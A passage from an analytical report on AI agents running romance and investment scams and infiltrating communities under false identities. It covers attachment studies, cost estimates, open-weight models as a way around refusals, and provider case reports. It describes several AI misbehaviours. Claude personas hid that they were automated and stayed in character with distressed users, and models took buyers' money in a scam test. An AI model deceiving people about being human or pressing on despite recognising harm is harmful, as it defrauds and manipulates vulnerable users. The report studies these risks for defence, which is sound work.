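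It is less clear how much consistency a target demands. People forget things and contradict themselves, and the WhatsApp participants forgave a forgotten name. But the agent had only a week to make mistakes. A friend who gives two different causes for his mother's death over three months is harder to excuse than one who forgets your name once.

### Attachment over several weeks

Studies of openly artificial companions have run for longer. The largest is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each participant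 to one version.

Participants liked the warm versions at first, but the appeal faded. In the first conversation, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks went by.

Participants still became more attached to the AI. Their sadness when the conversations ended rose by about two points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

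The researchers also checked what people did. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random. People who had talked to the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often, so doing so isn't purely a sign of affection.

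The combination is worrying because a long con can continue even if the target enjoys the fourth week less than the first, as long as they don't want the conversation to stop. A threat to disappear could then be quite powerful, though the study didn't test whether attached people would make sacrifices for the AI.

Kirk and colleagues also found that moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. An agent that declares its love on the second day may therefore do worse than one that holds back.

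Memory had surprisingly little effect. Some versions of the AI could use a participant's earlier conversations. People noticed, rating the AI's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without, but it made little difference to how much they liked the AI or how attached they became. Warm versions even seemed more personal without memory. These findings may not apply to a hidden agent, though. When people know they're talking to an AI, they can put a forgotten detail down to poor memory, but if someone who claims to love them forgets what their job is, they may start to wonder who is writing.

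Attachment may also involve giving care. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that people want to look after AI companions as well as be comforted by them, and that they rarely feel this way about celebrities or objects. It draws on scattered evidence, but the idea fits the "sick day" in the WhatsApp experiment, when the agent gave participants a chance to be kind to it.

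Some people may form these bonds quickly. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their view of the new chatbot was becoming similar to their view of their own companion. But the participants already liked this kind of relationship, so the result is weak evidence about how a sceptical stranger would respond.

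Another trial appears to contradict the WhatsApp result. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted a real person felt less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal.

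People may have done better in that trial for several reasons. It measured loneliness rather than trust, and the human partners were fellow newcomers who had their own reasons to make friends, not employees following a scam playbook. The students also knew when they were talking to an AI. If much of the comfort in a message comes from believing that a person chose to write it, an agent posing as a person has an advantage over a chatbot that is openly an AI, and studies of openly artificial companions may underestimate how attached a scam victim could become. Testing this would require a trial in which the same agent talks to two groups for several weeks and only one group knows it is an AI.

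## Are agents cheaper than human scammers?

Insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 said trafficked workers were still cheaper than agents, but *Cheap Date?*, from December 2026, puts the saving from agents at more than 90%. Both could be right, because the insiders were thinking of hosted services like ChatGPT, while the estimate is for open-weight models that came out later.

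### A romance scam on simulated targets

Francis, Bright and Gallacher built a synthetic online environment that linked a dating service, a social network and webmail. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that they gave each of 19 models ten attempts at a romance scam. A run succeeded if the agent sent the target an email that asked for a bank transfer and included payment details. Human reviewers checked the system's judgements about which tasks the agents had completed.

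Agents reached that point in 21 of the 190 runs (11%), always with an open-weight model. Since each model had only ten attempts, at least three models must have succeeded. Very small models weren't capable enough to complete the sequence. The leading closed models generally stopped earlier, and the researchers conclude that these models' safety features hold up against this kind of scam.

The researchers programmed the targets to comply so that they could observe the agents at every step. A success therefore shows that an agent can navigate three services and ask for money, but gives little evidence of whether a real person would pay. The targets' compliance may also make the scam look cheaper than it would be in practice, because a wary target takes more messages to persuade. The researchers suggest testing longer interactions, less compliant targets and account bans next.

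### What the 90% saving depends on

Successful runs with an open-weight model cost about $0.20 on average, which covers only the use of the model, not the other costs of running a scam. EconoTimes also gives an average of about $0.30 per run.

It also leaves out the failures. If the $0.30 average applies to all 190 runs, the experiment cost about $57, or $2.71 for each of the 21 successes. That overstates a scammer's costs, because a scammer would soon drop the models that refused or got lost. A model that cost $0.30 per run and succeeded half the time would cost $0.60 per success.

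An agent saves 90% only if the human labour it replaces costs ten times as much, which is $2 per scam for a $0.20 agent and $6 for a $0.60 agent. If the labour costs $2, the $0.60 agent saves only 70%. The result depends heavily on what scam workers cost and on whether the comparison counts failures by both agents and humans.

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, built agents that talked to a victim by voice, asked for login details and then used them. The researchers simulated the calls with a credulous victim and didn't test persuasion. Nine of 25 attempts succeeded, at an average cost of under $0.75, but that average covers only the successful attempts. The bank transfer scam cost $2.51 and worked once in five tries. If each failure cost as much as the success, getting one successful transfer cost about $12.55.

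*I Do Intend to Deliver* avoids this problem by dividing the total cost by the number of payments. Its 1,200 simulated conversations cost at most $18, including the model that played the buyer, and 737 ended with the buyer paying, so each payment cost at most about 2.5 cents. But in the scam it tested, a seller offers free patio furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. The typical successful conversation was over by the third turn, so the study doesn't show what a two-month romance scam would cost.

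### Why trafficked workers could still be cheaper

Long conversations cost more partly because a model has to process its instructions and the recent messages again before every reply. If these come to 5,000 tokens each time, an agent that sends 50 replies a day processes 250,000 tokens a day, or 7.5 million over 30 days. The table compares the cost of processing those tokens with the $50 a day that a worker costs the compound. All the prices are invented, and the table omits the small cost of writing the replies.

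| Who writes the messages | Assumed cost | One 30-day conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on a leading hosted model | $3 per million tokens | $22.50 |
| Agent on a mid-sized open-weight model | $0.20 per million tokens | $1.50 |
| Worker with 100 conversations a day | $50 a day | $15 |
| Worker with 20 conversations a day | $50 a day | $75 |

With these numbers, the busy worker costs less than the leading model, as the insiders said, but ten times as much as the open-weight model. If the worker can manage only 20 conversations, both agents are cheaper.

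A hundred conversations a day is realistic for some workers. In an Associated Press investigation, *Four days to make victims fall in love*, Kinetz (2026) describes an Indian man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar who chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, using software built with American companies' AI models. Records he smuggled out show he targeted about 50,000 people in a month, though he can't have had long conversations with more than a fraction of them. His case shows that AI also makes human scammers cheaper by letting each of them handle more people, so agents have to compete with workers who already use AI.

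A syndicate that already runs a compound has another reason to keep its workers. It has paid for the building and arranged protection from the local authorities, so one more conversation costs it very little. Someone starting without a compound would have to pay for all of this, which makes agents far more attractive to them. *How Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams*, from the consulting firm BCG, warns that the technology could draw in thousands of new scammers. Newcomers may therefore fully automate trust-building before the established syndicates do.

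### Open-weight models as a way around refusals

The insiders' crews depended on OpenAI, which could close their accounts. Thirty of the 34 people interviewed about AI said that operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Bosses also strictly forbade the operators to use Chinese models, because they feared government surveillance. Running an open-weight model on their own computers would remove both the risk of losing accounts and the risk of surveillance.

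A scammer who ran an open model locally would not pay per token. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), a study of AI agents that pose as people in online surveys, ran its local models on one desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. Once someone owns the hardware, each extra run costs essentially only the electricity. But a survey takes minutes, and a scammer with thousands of conversations would need many more machines.

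BCG estimates that open models typically catch up with the leading models within six to 12 months, and that versions without safeguards usually appear within days of an open model's release. If so, refusals by the leading models would delay scammers by about a year at most.

Those refusals are also less dependable than *Cheap Date?* suggests. In the marketplace test, xAI's Grok refused in all 120 conversations, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 took the buyer's money in 90, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 78 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 25. Sonnet had recognised the possible scam in 65 of those 78 conversations. In one of these, it reasoned that the seller was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had nothing to deliver. Neither study used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

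The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The marketplace instructions never used the word "scam", and a delivery fee looks ordinary. Instructions to go from a dating profile to a request for a bank transfer make the scam much more obvious. If a crew used an agent only to build trust and left the money to a person, the model would have even less evidence of a scam. Gressel and colleagues had no trouble running their WhatsApp agent on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Refusals may stop a closed model from running a whole scam but do little to stop it from building trust, which is the longest stage.

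### Who becomes worth pursuing

Cheaper conversation also changes who gets targeted. Let *p* be the chance that a target eventually pays, *L* the amount they would lose and *C* the cost of cultivating them. A scammer who only cares about profit should continue when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose cultivating a target costs $50 and a victim loses $5,000. The scammer breaks even on a target with a 1% chance of paying. If agents cut the cost by 90%, to $5, the break-even chance falls to 0.1%, and people with a chance between 0.1% and 1% become profitable to target.

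How much this matters depends on how many such people there are. Here is an invented group of 100,000 people who have answered a first message.

| Group | People | Chance that each pays | Expected takings per person | Worth $50? | Worth $5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 1,000 | 3% | $150 | Yes | Yes |
| Doubtful | 9,000 | 0.5% | $25 | No | Yes |
| Unlikely | 90,000 | 0.05% | $2.50 | No | No |

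A human crew would pursue only the 1,000 promising targets, spending $50,000 to defraud 30 of them. With agents, the same $50,000 would let it pursue all 10,000 people in the first two groups and defraud 75. Ten times as many people would spend weeks with a fake friend or partner, but only two and a half times as many would lose money.

By the same formula, at a 1% chance of payment, cheap agents would lower the smallest theft worth attempting from $5,000 to $500. Crews now drop people who have little to steal, but agents would give them a reason to keep pursuing those people.

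The hypothetical $5,000 loss is realistic for ordinary romance scams. NT Consumer Affairs' *Let's aim for more happily-ever-afters, fewer scams, in 2026* (2026), from the consumer agency of Australia's Northern Territory, puts the average Australian loss in 2025 at more than A$8,500. Losses in romance-baiting are often far larger, so the threshold there should already be tiny. A $50,000 loss would justify spending $50 on someone with a 0.1% chance of paying.

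Romance-baiting crews still drop people early because their workers have limited time. Keeping a doubtful target means neglecting a better one, and the lost income can be far more than it costs to house and feed the worker. An agent's operator can start another copy and keep both targets. For these crews, agents' extra capacity may matter more than their lower price.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used similar reasoning in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending an email to a million people costs almost nothing, but somebody has to answer each reply. A believable story would attract many people who later become suspicious and never pay. An absurd story about a Nigerian fortune puts most of them off immediately, so the few who reply are unusually gullible and worth a scammer's time.

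If an agent can answer everyone for a few dollars or less, scammers have less need for that filter. They can use a plausible story that attracts more cautious people, which would make the old advice to look out for stories that are too strange to be true less useful.

Lower costs would also weaken one defence. Volunteers and programs that pose as victims make scammers waste expensive work on false leads. If cultivating a target cost $5 instead of $50, each decoy would lose the scammer a tenth as much money. Decoys would remain just as useful for learning where the scammer receives money.

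### The costs that remain

Agents make only the conversation cheaper, but the example so far has applied the 90% saving to the whole cost of cultivating a target. If chatting accounts for $30 of the $50, and profiles, phone numbers and other expenses for the remaining $20, a 90% cut in the cost of chatting brings the total down to $23. The threshold then falls from 1% to 0.46%, not 0.1%.

Accounts are probably the most important of these other costs, because platforms can ban them. Suppose a suspicious target has a 5% chance of getting a profile banned, and the profile's identity documents cost $85, the middle of the range that insiders gave Gressel and colleagues. That adds an expected $4.25 to the cost of pursuing that target, almost as much as the $5 for the agent. A ban also cuts the scammer off from every other target the profile is talking to who hasn't yet moved to another messenger.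 Even with cheap agents, scammers would have good reason to drop people who seem likely to report them. The people newly at risk would mostly be those who are poorer or slower to respond.

A fake trading platform costs about $200, which is little per victim when a crew can use it on many people. Building the agent can be cheap too. In 2024, Fang and colleagues built theirs with only 1,051 lines of code, most of which handled live voice calls.

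Laundering is different because its cost rises with the scam's revenue. If launderers kept 20% (another invented figure), the crew would receive $4,000 of each $5,000, and a threshold of 0.1% would rise to 0.125%. That would hardly change who is worth pursuing. A shortage of mule accounts could still limit how many victims a crew can handle, though that limit seems to be high for cryptocurrency. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion through scam-linked accounts in four years.

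Extraction could become the main bottleneck. In the example with 10,000 targets, the senior operators would have to take money from 75 victims instead of 30 and deal with many more people who reach that stage and then back out. A syndicate would have to train more specialists or let agents ask for the money too.

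## What has been seen in real romance and investment scams

Documented cases range from scammers pasting messages into ChatGPT to dating apps where thousands of AI personas chatted with users, with no person writing the replies. None is a confirmed case of an agent building someone's trust for weeks so that its operator could take their savings.

### Workers who paste messages into ChatGPT

The interviews by Gressel and colleagues give the most detail on what happens inside the compounds. After weeks of training, operators follow a fixed routine. They copy the victim's latest messages, or the whole chat history, into ChatGPT, ask for a reply in a particular style, such as "upper-class professional", and paste the result back into the chat. ChatGPT assists the operator, but a person still sends every message.

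The researchers sorted each practice by how many of the 34 insiders mentioned it. Language tools and face-swapping were "routine", meaning at least 75% mentioned them. The "emerging" practices, which fewer than 35% (at most 11 people) mentioned, included using a model to vary the wrong-number texts and sharing libraries of successful prompts.

The researchers had heard of crews automating first contact, but not of any that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Ling Li, who studies the compounds, told Fortune (2025) that AI was already writing and sending the first messages in some of them. But Li is one of Gressel's co-authors, so this isn't independent confirmation.

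The lack of reports about automated trust-building is only moderately reassuring. If the 34 insiders had come from 34 randomly chosen operations, and 8% of all operations had automated trust-building, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the 34 came from an automated one. But the researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and several may have worked in the same compound. An operation that had replaced its chat workers would also have few of them left to interview.

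In more recent evidence, people are still doing the chatting. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who talked to more than 100 people on a typical shift, played a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. According to Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), he had four days to make each victim fall in love. An agent that could keep up a persona for a week, as the one in the WhatsApp experiment did, would last long enough for that. The ability to keep one up for months matters more to crews that work slowly.

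### The networks OpenAI has banned

OpenAI's cases look much like the insiders' accounts. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts used to translate and write comments for a romance-baiting network apparently based in Cambodia. The network often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their posts about golf.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a different way to build trust. A likely Cambodian network sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The messages invited people to a WhatsApp group where about half a dozen accounts were discussing investments. One played the expert and the others played investors with different levels of confidence. The scammers had invented the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in one block. No single persona had to win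 the target over, because the target could watch other people seem to get rich. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers blamed false reports from a competitor.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the network that Schneier wrote about. OpenAI began investigating the network after a lead from WhatsApp. It was probably based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams and also posed as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to create personas, translate and write messages, and forge documents such as passports. Their own messages suggest that they contacted hundreds of targets and that some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

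The Poipet network also used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs, which promised flights, meals and work permits, and to keep records of workers' debts and fines. A group that used AI agents for its conversations would have little reason to recruit chatters. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds built by syndicates in Myanmar since a crackdown the previous autumn, so the syndicates evidently still expected to need a lot of people.

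Jack Stubbs, OpenAI's lead scams investigator, calls the change "an evolution rather than a revolution" in Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*. The misuse he sees most often is basic translation.

### Recent prosecutions

In October 2026, three people, two of them Ghanaian twins, admitted to a romance scam that operated through dating apps and used AI-driven video, according to Money Talks News' *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (2026). The scam reached victims in 25 US states, Germany and Austria. Like the compounds' face-swapping software, AI video helps scammers when a target asks for a call and expects to see a face.

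*The Fake NFL Star Who Allegedly Used Google's AI* (Prada, 2026) describes a romance scam that allegedly brought in $1.3 million. Federal prosecutors say that the scammer flooded the web with false claims, which Google's AI then repeated as fact. If the prosecutors are right, looking up the supposed football player could have made a cautious target more convinced.

Also in October, prosecutors charged six people over a scheme run from Madagascar that used fake dating profiles and bogus NFTs, a type of digital collectible. About 800 victims lost more than $500,000 in total (Starks, 2026, *Prosecutors charge Madagascar scammers in NFT-stealing scheme*), or a little over $600 each on average. AI agents that are cheap to run might well produce many small losses like these, but we can't tell from the pattern alone whether anyone used one.

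### Software made for scammers

Some scammers use specialised AI tools. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot marketed for romance scams. The bot offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ" (emotionally intelligent) one. A scammer could ask it for a compliment to send to a target, a reply suited to a particular stage of the scam or a better profile picture. Its messages and linked channels were mainly in Chinese, and it supported scams aimed at the United States, Japan and Korea.

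The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users. That figure counts people using the tool, not victims, and Anthropic gives no figures for targets or losses. Anthropic found the bot through a lead from an independent researcher. The bot supplied text for a scammer to use, so this is another assisted case, but the help was available to far more people than a single crew.

Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests that some crews could automate more than this. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examines software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had described in interviews. Di Girolamo works for C4ADS, an American nonprofit that studies security threats, and investigated the software with the Associated Press.

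One of the programs, KT Smart Translation, lets workers chat on 14 platforms in more than 100 languages and lets supervisors read the conversations in Chinese. It includes a role-play chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, whose suggestions help workers pose as experts in a profession. Workers can give the chatbot information about the profession, which it keeps for later conversations. Di Girolamo points out that translation also lets compounds recruit workers regardless of the languages they speak. AI can therefore make human workers more useful to a syndicate as well as replace them.

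SCRM Champion, sold by a company called 007TG, came closer to running conversations itself. It combined chats from 15 platforms, generated automatic replies and suggested follow-ups. It also let users check whether a colleague had already talked to a target, and was advertised as offering automatic transfers from one user to another. In a scam compound, these features could handle some of the small talk and the hand-over to a senior operator.

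Another 007TG program, CloudSeven, monitored workers' screens and wrote reports on their behaviour. Its code could connect to more than 20 models and model providers, including several families of open-weight models, so its customers could easily switch if one provider cut them off. These included Chinese models, which the bosses in the insider interviews had forbidden, so that rule may not apply everywhere.

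It is less clear how scammers used these features. Ordinary customer-service software also sends automatic replies, and a program's ability to do so doesn't show that crews let it talk to victims unsupervised. Di Girolamo also couldn't find out exactly which models SCRM Champion used, because its code was encrypted. TRM Labs, an analytics company, traced cryptocurrency payments for the Associated Press and found that scammers who bought these tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. That figure covers all their takings, and nobody knows how much of it was due to AI.

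007TG sold its software through at least 13 Telegram channels until it shut down in December 2025, which it blamed on hackers. Hughes and colleagues found nobody on the forums they searched selling a service that used agents to run cybercrime, but part of the market for scam automation may be in Telegram channels like these.

### A fake dating agency in Indonesia

The "Date Bait" network is the clearest example of a semi-automated scam. It advertised a high-end dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis" to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot greeted them, offered a menu of women and types of relationship, then sent them to Telegram with a promo code.

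OpenAI describes a scam in which "receptionists" on Telegram, run partly by people and partly by software, made conversations with men more romantic and sexually explicit. They directed the men to dating platforms where an AI-written news feed congratulated invented customers on winning prizes. Once a target seemed to trust the receptionist, a human "mentor" took over and gave him "missions" that cost more each time, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. Finally, the scammers demanded one larger payment, which they called the "kill", and then blocked him.

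The scammers also used ChatGPT to help manage the work. Its daily reports listed the staff assigned to each man and the scammers' estimate of how much they could take from him in the final payment. The network had separate departments for finding leads, reception and supervision.

OpenAI judges the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' own messages suggest they were taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. If we assume $3,000 a day and 300 victims a month, each victim would lose $300 on average, far less than in typical romance-baiting. Some demands were larger. In one letter, the scammers told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at the exchange rate of early 2026 it was about $1,200.

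OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one customer that had connected its own software to the models, but doesn't explain how it first noticed them.

### Dating apps full of AI personas

The largest and most automated case is the network of dating apps in Anthropic's September 2026 report. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. The report confirms the press figures of more than 4,700 personas and at least 25,000 users, and dates the two-week period to April 2026.

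The personas could send messages without human approval. The studio instructed them to move each user through a fixed series of conversational stages, never admit to being automated, and avoid requests for photos or video calls. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and kept a record of users who seemed to doubt that their match was human.

The apps showed users about one real person for every three AI personas. The real people were gig workers who took video calls and followed users back on social media, which made the apps look authentic. When a worker chatted, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one, so even a user who had matched with a real person might be reading text written by a model.

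Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. For 25,000 users, that is about 94 each, or nearly seven a day, but the true average could be lower because 25,000 is a minimum. Many users probably chatted with several personas, and two weeks of data can't show how long any one relationship lasted. The case shows that AI can keep a very large number of conversations going with real people, but not how many users became attached to a persona.

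Users could send a limited number of messages before they had to buy coins to continue. Anthropic says the operation's targets were mostly in the United States. It does not say how much users spent in total or how it first noticed the network, which reached Claude through resellers that hid where the requests came from.

The scam was hard to detect from the conversations alone because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the chats didn't show the payments or the false advertising. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, the model mentioned the harm in its written reasoning but continued in character.

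### Which cases are autonomous long cons?

The dating apps count as autonomous because Claude ran the personas' conversations without a person in the loop. But they weren't a long con in the usual sense, since the studio earned money from each extra batch of messages and didn't need to build up to one big request.

People ran this business before AI. ICIJ (2026), an international network of investigative journalists, describes paid-chat dating platforms that work with marketing firms, whose "chat operators" improve models' profiles and translate their love notes in real time. The platforms deny paying models to pose as genuine dates.

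A romance-baiting crew earns nothing from conversation until the target trusts the persona enough to invest. A paid-chat app earns money from the conversation itself, so an agent that is pleasant to talk to can be profitable there even if no user would trust it with their savings. We therefore expect paid chat to become fully automated first, and the app network is only weak evidence that investment fraud will soon be fully automated too.

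| Case | Degree of automation | Long con? | Evidence of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds in the insider interviews | Assisted, with some automated contact | Yes | Large losses, but AI's contribution is unknown |
| Poipet network | Assisted | In some of its scams | Scammers' messages mention thousands of dollars per victim |
| Telegram bot | Assisted | Depends on the user | None published |
| SCRM Champion | Semi-automated, if crews used its automatic replies | Depends on the user | Buyers of this and similar tools took in tens of millions of dollars |
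| "Date Bait" | Semi-automated | Unclear | Scammers' messages suggest thousands of dollars a day |
| Dating-app network | Autonomous chat, with people for video calls | No | Users bought coins, but the total is unknown |

"Date Bait" is hard to classify because OpenAI doesn't say how long the receptionists spent on each man. Like romance-baiting, it involved a hand-over and rising payments, but its targets had answered an advertisement for a paid service. They may have expected to spend money from the start, so the scammers probably needed less trust to get the first payment.

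### Why the published cases can mislead

Anthropic chose the cases in the table for their novelty and states that they "aren't typical misuse", so the proportion that are autonomous, about one in six, is not an estimate for scams in general. Its report is unlikely to include more ordinary uses, such as a scam crew translating romantic messages with Claude.

The published cases are also a tiny fraction of the total. OpenAI (2025) had reported on just over 40 networks in about 20 months, including hackers and propagandists as well as scammers. In its October 2025 scam report, the company estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. If "millions" means at least two million, scammers used ChatGPT more than 650,000 times a month.

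Choosing novel cases makes scams look more automated than they are, but providers can't monitor the use of open-weight models, which makes scams look less automated. Providers sometimes learn about such use by accident. OpenAI found out that a Chinese influence operation was running models locally because someone involved had used ChatGPT to edit the operation's status reports. A scam crew that never used a hosted model would leave no such trace. There is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

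Outsiders also supplied the leads in several cases. A researcher pointed Anthropic to the Telegram bot, WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to the Poipet network, and OpenAI banned three more accounts after the Associated Press shared its findings. This suggests providers miss a good deal of misuse on their own services, even though they have the logs.

Providers learn about losses mostly from the scammers. A worker with a quota may exaggerate, and a supervisor can only guess what a victim will pay. Providers normally can't see the bank transfer or ask the victim, so the figures for "Date Bait" and Poipet are leads for investigators rather than measured losses.

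Evidence from police investigations has different gaps. The FBI's Operation Blackout has seized roughly $17 billion tied to scam compounds, according to its director in *Inside Operation Blackout* (DiMella, 2026). Investigators can find a compound from satellite images, escaped workers and large flows of money, so their cases will mostly involve operations with many staff. Prosecutions also come months or years after the crime, so cases from 2026 partly reflect older technology.

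Together, the interviews, job advertisements and new buildings are good evidence that the large syndicates still rely on people. They are much weaker evidence about small new groups that use an open-weight model and have no compound. Such a group would have no trafficked workers to interview and no provider monitoring its traffic, and its victims might never learn that they had been talking to a machine.

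## Agents that join communities under false identities

A romance scammer has to convince one person, usually in private, while someone who joins a forum or a software project under a false identity is seen by many members. Their earlier posts and contributions stay visible, so trust they earn from one member can carry over to others who have never spoken to them. They may want something other than money, such as influence over what members believe, access to something the members maintain, or people to recruit.

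An audience also means that more people could notice something wrong. If each of *n* members independently has a probability *q* of spotting the deception, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each person who looks closely has an independent 1% chance of spotting the agent, there is an 87% chance that at least one person in a group of 200 such people will spot it. But the people who look closely may be a small fraction of a community's members.

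### The xz Utils backdoor

The standard example of patience in this kind of deception is the case of XZ Utils, a free compression tool, in which AI had no known role. One unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained the tool. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 software packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, used it.

Someone using the name Jia Tan began earning Collin's trust in October 2021, according to *Closing the Chain* (2025). *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) records that Jia Tan eventually wrote more than 500 patches, or proposed code changes, for several projects. That is about four a week until the backdoor appeared in February 2024. Much of the work was useful, and *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that most of Jia Tan's legitimate-seeming contributions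 to XZ Utils are still in the code. One early change to another project replaced a function with a less secure one, which looks suspicious in retrospect, but nobody noticed at the time, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024).

In April 2022, Jigar Kumar complained, "Patches spend years on this mailing list," although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. In May, Dennis Ens asked whether a related version of the software still had a maintainer. Collin apologised the same day for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan might have "a bigger role in the future", according to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. Neither Kumar nor Ens had posted on the list before, and researchers suspect that both were sock puppets, extra accounts run by whoever was behind Jia Tan.

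The pressure continued for months, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. Jia Tan published their first release of the software in March 2023. That July, they switched off a feature in an outside service that automatically tests the code, which made the later attack harder to detect. In February 2024, they added the backdoor, hidden in files that looked like test data. It would have let anyone with the right key run commands on an affected computer through its remote login program.

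A technical fault exposed the attack. The backdoor caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that programmers use to find memory problems, and the attacker, a maintainer known as Jia Tan, released a new version five days later, according to the timeline in *Wolves in the Repository* (2025). Andres Freund, a software developer who had noticed slow logins and similar errors, traced them to XZ Utils. The public warning came on 29 March, about five weeks after the first release with the backdoor.

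The mailing list was public, so anyone could have asked why strangers were suddenly so impatient. But the person they were pressuring was almost the only one in a position to judge Jia Tan. *Wolves in the Repository* concludes that even with hindsight, Jia Tan's behaviour is hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic volunteer's.

### What an agent could add in open source

Most of Jia Tan's work over two years was writing code and emails. An agent could do this, and could also write the complaints from the supporting accounts. A person or team had to spend more than two years on XZ Utils, with no guarantee that Collin would share control. The larger change would be that an operator with agents could approach many small projects at once and drop the ones whose maintainers resist, much as romance-baiting crews drop unpromising targets. The operator would still need a working backdoor that nobody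 notices, and the XZ attempt failed because someone noticed the backdoor.

An agent that sends patches from an account labelled as an AI isn't using a false identity, however good a reputation it builds. It becomes deceptive if it claims to be a person, or if its operator hides what the contributions are for. A label only prevents the first kind of deception. Pseudonyms aren't unusual in open source, and Collin needed to know the plan behind Jia Tan's patches more than a real name, but a labelled agent could pursue the same plan.

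Participants in a government meeting on software security stressed the importance of knowing who develops a piece of software and whether to trust them (*S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, 2026). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review each change, so that no project depends on a single maintainer. This would help against both people and agents, but only if the reviewers are independent. If one operator runs three of the four accounts that approve a change, the extra reviews add little. Many small projects would also struggle to find enough reviewers.

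### The experiment on r/changemyview

The best evidence about hidden AI in a real community comes from an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post AI-written comments on the forum without telling its members, its moderators or Reddit.

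The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes software that randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software produced 16 possible replies to each post, and a model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked the winning reply for harmful content. Because a person approved every comment, the accounts weren't autonomous, although software did nearly everything else.

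| Who or what wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the post and guessed personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| Models with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

Guessing the poster's personal details, the most intrusive part of the design, added only about one percentage point. With roughly 160 posts in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but the models beat the average commenter even without a profile of the poster.

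That average is easy to beat, since it includes anyone who left a quick reply, while each AI comment was the best of 16 candidates. The researchers therefore also compared the accounts with individual users who commented regularly. The models with personal details did better than about 99% of those users.

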